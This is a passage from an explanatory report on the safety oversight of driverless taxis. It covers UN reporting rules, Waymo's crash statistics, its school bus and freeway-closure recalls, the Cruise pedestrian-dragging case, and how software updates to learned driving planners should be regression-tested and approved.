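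The result also depends on when the researchers measured headway. The distance is necessarily small just before a rear-end crash, so a measurement that runs up to the impact partly detects the crash itself. Headway also doesn't include the sideways distance between vehicles and cyclists. A taxi could keep a safe following distance behind every cyclist and then pass each one at 80 centimetres, so the manufacturer needs separate evidence that its own indicators predict harm to cyclists. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to other datasets and to collect data in the field.

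### What manufacturers have to report

Both UN texts require monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, GTR No. 26 establishes a framework for monitoring and reporting after deployment to promote safety over the vehicles' life. Earlier guidelines from the UN working party gave monitoring three purposes: checking whether the risk estimated before approval was right, adding newly discovered scenarios to a shared collection, and passing on lessons from serious accidents to other manufacturers. The guidelines distinguished short-term reports on individual safety-critical occurrences from periodic reports on the whole fleet. For the taxi, a collision with a cyclist would call for a short-term report, and the yearly rate of close passes would go in a periodic report.

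Some of these duties may soon change. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments on safety management and in-service reporting, and the United Kingdom asked what manufacturers should report after a vehicle enters a minimal risk condition. Authorities and manufacturers can compare their interpretations of the rules at a new UN workshop on implementation, which first met that month.

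The definition of a reportable occurrence matters more than the deadline for reporting it. If only collisions counted, a manufacturer would not have to report a planner that regularly broke traffic law but had not yet led to a collision. Two of the most instructive failures of recent years involved no collisions.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the largest published crash record of any driverless fleet. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 actual crashes against 1,026 expected, or 0.7 against 3.8 per million miles. With 185 crashes, chance could move the reduction only between about 79% and 85%, so a serious error would have to come from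 the comparison with human drivers.

Waymo explained its method in papers on earlier versions of the analysis. It counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the areas where its cars operate. It then raises the human figure to allow for injuries not reported to the police, and weights it towards the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo chose these adjustments itself, though both are reasonable. If the allowance for unreported injuries increased the human figure by half, leaving it out would lower the reduction from 82% to 73%.

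Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It covers 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same four cities. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall, and its injury-crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo drove few miles there.

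The IIHS researchers judged that 22% of 736 reported crashes were serious enough for a police report, and 64 of those happened in autonomous mode. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Counting twice as many of Waymo's crashes would have lowered the reduction from 68% to 37%. However, about half of all human crashes are never reported to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is sceptical because crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort than data on human drivers. The study's lead author, Eric Teoh, considers current data collection too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously.

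The two studies together are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver in those cities. They cannot show much about deaths. At the American rate used in the RAND calculation, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles, and the count could be zero or six by chance alone. The average driver is also a lower standard than the UN's competent and careful driver. The 271 million miles also combine many software versions, so a fault that lasts two months in one version and happens not to hurt anyone would not show up in the injury rate.

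### Stopped school buses

Such a fault appeared in Waymo's cars in September 2025. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, with its red lights flashing and a stop sign extended on an arm from its side. Waymo's own account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

1. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet had it by mid-September.
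2. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the event, later identified as the first of its kind.
3. In October engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause.
4. On 30 October a company committee decided to issue a correction outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.
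5. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board decided on a formal recall.

The cause was a combination of two functions. Waymo's software had long included a feature that keeps its cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. This feature caused no trouble at school bus stops with the old predictions, but with the new ones the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and drove it past the bus to clear the road. Police or school authorities issued 12 citations, but there were no collisions.

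The requirements to stay stopped for a school bus and not to obstruct one had no reliable order of priority. Ranking the requirement to stay stopped higher would have kept the car stationary whatever the prediction was, and the correction introduced that ranking.

Sources outside Waymo also revealed the problem. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report about a car in Atlanta, and cameras on buses in Austin recorded violations. Such sources are essential because a car that fails to recognise a bus will not log an encounter with one.

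Violations continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigators, the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Remote assistance is supposed to work best when a vehicle can wait, but here a person turned a correct decision into a violation. The missing requirement is a limit on how much authority a single answer has. Waiting a little longer does almost no harm, so the software could require a second confirmation before moving whenever the car's own cameras detect what may be flashing lights.

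NHTSA defined the behaviour under investigation more broadly than Waymo did in its recall. NHTSA's definition includes passing a bus that is preparing to load, loading or just finishing, and passing at any time while the stop arm is out. Waymo had described only cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then moved off too soon. A manufacturer that defines a defect by its first known cause can correct that cause and still leave the dangerous behaviour in place. Koopman also concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem.

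In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the correction was adequate. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had reported the correction complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but citations depend on someone recording the violation, and schools were closed for the summer during part of that period.

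Human drivers break the same rule an estimated 42 million times a year, according to Education Week (2026). Of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin that January morning, five had human drivers. These figures give context for Waymo's record, but they do not lower the standard, because a competent and careful driver stops.

### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. The entries up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the October and November incidents come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

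| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| 8 June | | Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles |
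| 16 to 29 June | | Waymo installed new software, and freeway driving resumed on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents | |
| 9 November | Three more | California barred Waymo from its freeways two days later |

In its June recall report to NHTSA, Waymo said the Bay Area entries happened because the software wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. Correcting the order of the rules fixes only the first fault. If the car does not recognise the closure, engineers have to improve perception or supply the closure from a map. The June software addressed both faults and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo added better information about planned closures and more remote assistance.

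The cars still entered closed lanes 11 times in 40 days that autumn, so the correction was insufficient. It may still have helped, but the number of incidents is hard to interpret without the number of closures that the cars handled correctly. A manufacturer should report both the incidents and the correctly handled closures.

Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the recurring entries an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) gives 5 November as the date when three cars entered a closure on Highway 101. In a separate incident on Highway 280, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder. Police cars moving slowly across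 the lanes close a road as effectively as cones do, but a requirement that mentions only signs and cones would not cover them.

The state restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its new recall covers all 4,488 vehicles and had no software remedy at the end of November. For now, Waymo is correcting the problem by taking freeways out of the ODD, which works at once and requires no confidence in the planner. Waymo filed a second recall the same day because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a failure that resembles the one at school buses. It had already corrected that one.

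### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a much worse failure on 2 October 2023. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 6 metres at up to roughly 11 km/h.

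Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. But Cruise's software did not require the car to confirm that nobody was underneath or beside it before moving. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November and changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after a crash of this kind.

Cruise estimated in the recall report that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Realistic test driving would not have found such a rare hazard. A hazard analysis could have identified it before any accident if somebody had asked where a person might be after the car hit them. The taxi's engineers should ask the same question about a fallen cyclist.

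California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The company's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, and in September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A reporting duty should therefore cover what the vehicle did after the impact, and authorities need access to the recorded data to check the company's account.

### How an update breaks something that worked

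In the school bus case, engineers changed the prediction software, and the failure appeared in a planning feature that nobody had changed. Tests of the new predictions alone could have shown an improvement.

An improved component can also remove a safety margin that nobody knew about. Suppose the taxi's old prediction software overestimated the speed of oncoming cars by 10%. For the shortest pass, the planner therefore required about 166 metres of clear road instead of 158. A more accurate version removes those 8 metres. If the planner tends to start its passes a little late, the extra distance may have kept them safe.

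Retraining the planner itself also risks changing its behaviour in situations that engineers didn't intend to affect. They can change one line of hand-written code and leave the rest alone, but training adjusts weights that the network uses in many situations. If they add 10,000 recordings of cargo bikes, the planner may learn to give cargo bikes more room but also handle wobbling children differently. The added data also makes already rare situations a smaller share of the dataset, so they have even less influence on training.

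An overall score can improve even when an update leaves some road users worse off. Suppose engineers run versions 4.2 and 4.3 through the same 30,000 deliberately difficult simulated passes. Version 4.2 fails 30 and version 4.3 fails 20. If only five failures are common to both, the update fixed 25 and introduced 15. If 12 of the new failures involve handcycles, handcycle riders are worse off, and the update fails the test that Bonnefon and colleagues recommend for every new version.

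### The evidence an update needs

Regression testing means checking that a change has not broken what worked before. For a learned planner, the evidence should include:

- **Past failures.** Engineers rerun every failure from their own fleet and comparable ones from others, such as a bus with its stop arm out, a closed lane and a person under the car. They also vary the details, since the planner may have learned the original cases by heart.
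- **Paired results.** Both versions face the same scenarios, and engineers examine each new failure individually, whatever the total.
- **The complete software.** The tests cover the whole ADS even if only one part has changed.
- **A silent trial.** The new version runs in the taxis without controlling them, and engineers study the moments when it would have acted differently. This is only an open-loop test, so it cannot replace the others.
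- **A staged release.** A few taxis get the update first, with the old version ready to return.

A staged release limits the harm from whatever the other tests miss. Suppose version 4.3 raises the rate of close passes from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Five taxis running it make 3,000 passes in 12 days, with an average of three close passes instead of 0.3. If two close passes are enough to stop the release, the manufacturer has an 80% chance of catching the bad version in that time and a 4% chance of stopping a good one by mistake.

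Waymo decided to correct the software 38 days after the first known school bus event. Over 38 days, the faulty version would cause about 190 close passes if it ran on the full fleet of a hundred taxis, but only about ten if it ran on five.

### When an update needs new approval

UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects an approved system and to go back to the authority if it does. The effect of this rule, like that of WP.29's position on AI updates, depends largely on what counts as a significant change. Changes in behaviour are a better measure than the number of altered weights, because retraining alters nearly all the weights even when the driving stays the same. Such changes include overtaking where the taxi used to wait, leaving different gaps, or failing in new scenarios.

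Requiring full approval for every update would also be dangerous, because it would delay safety fixes. Waymo began installing its school bus correction six days after deciding on it. If an authority had taken two months to approve it, the cars would have continued passing school buses unless someone had kept them off the affected streets. The Dutch proposal for an AI management system would avoid this delay by relying on audited processes. However, Waymo had a monitoring team, a field safety committee and a safety board, and its first correction was still not enough.

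A workable compromise is to make it easier to restrict the service than to extend it. The manufacturer should be free to take a street, a manoeuvre or a type of road out of service within hours, and need only inform the authority. For routine retraining, the authority could agree in advance on the tests, the limits for each group of road users and the size of the first stage, then check the results. Anything that lets the taxi do more than before, such as overtaking cyclists at night or returning to a type of road after a recall, should need approval based on new evidence.
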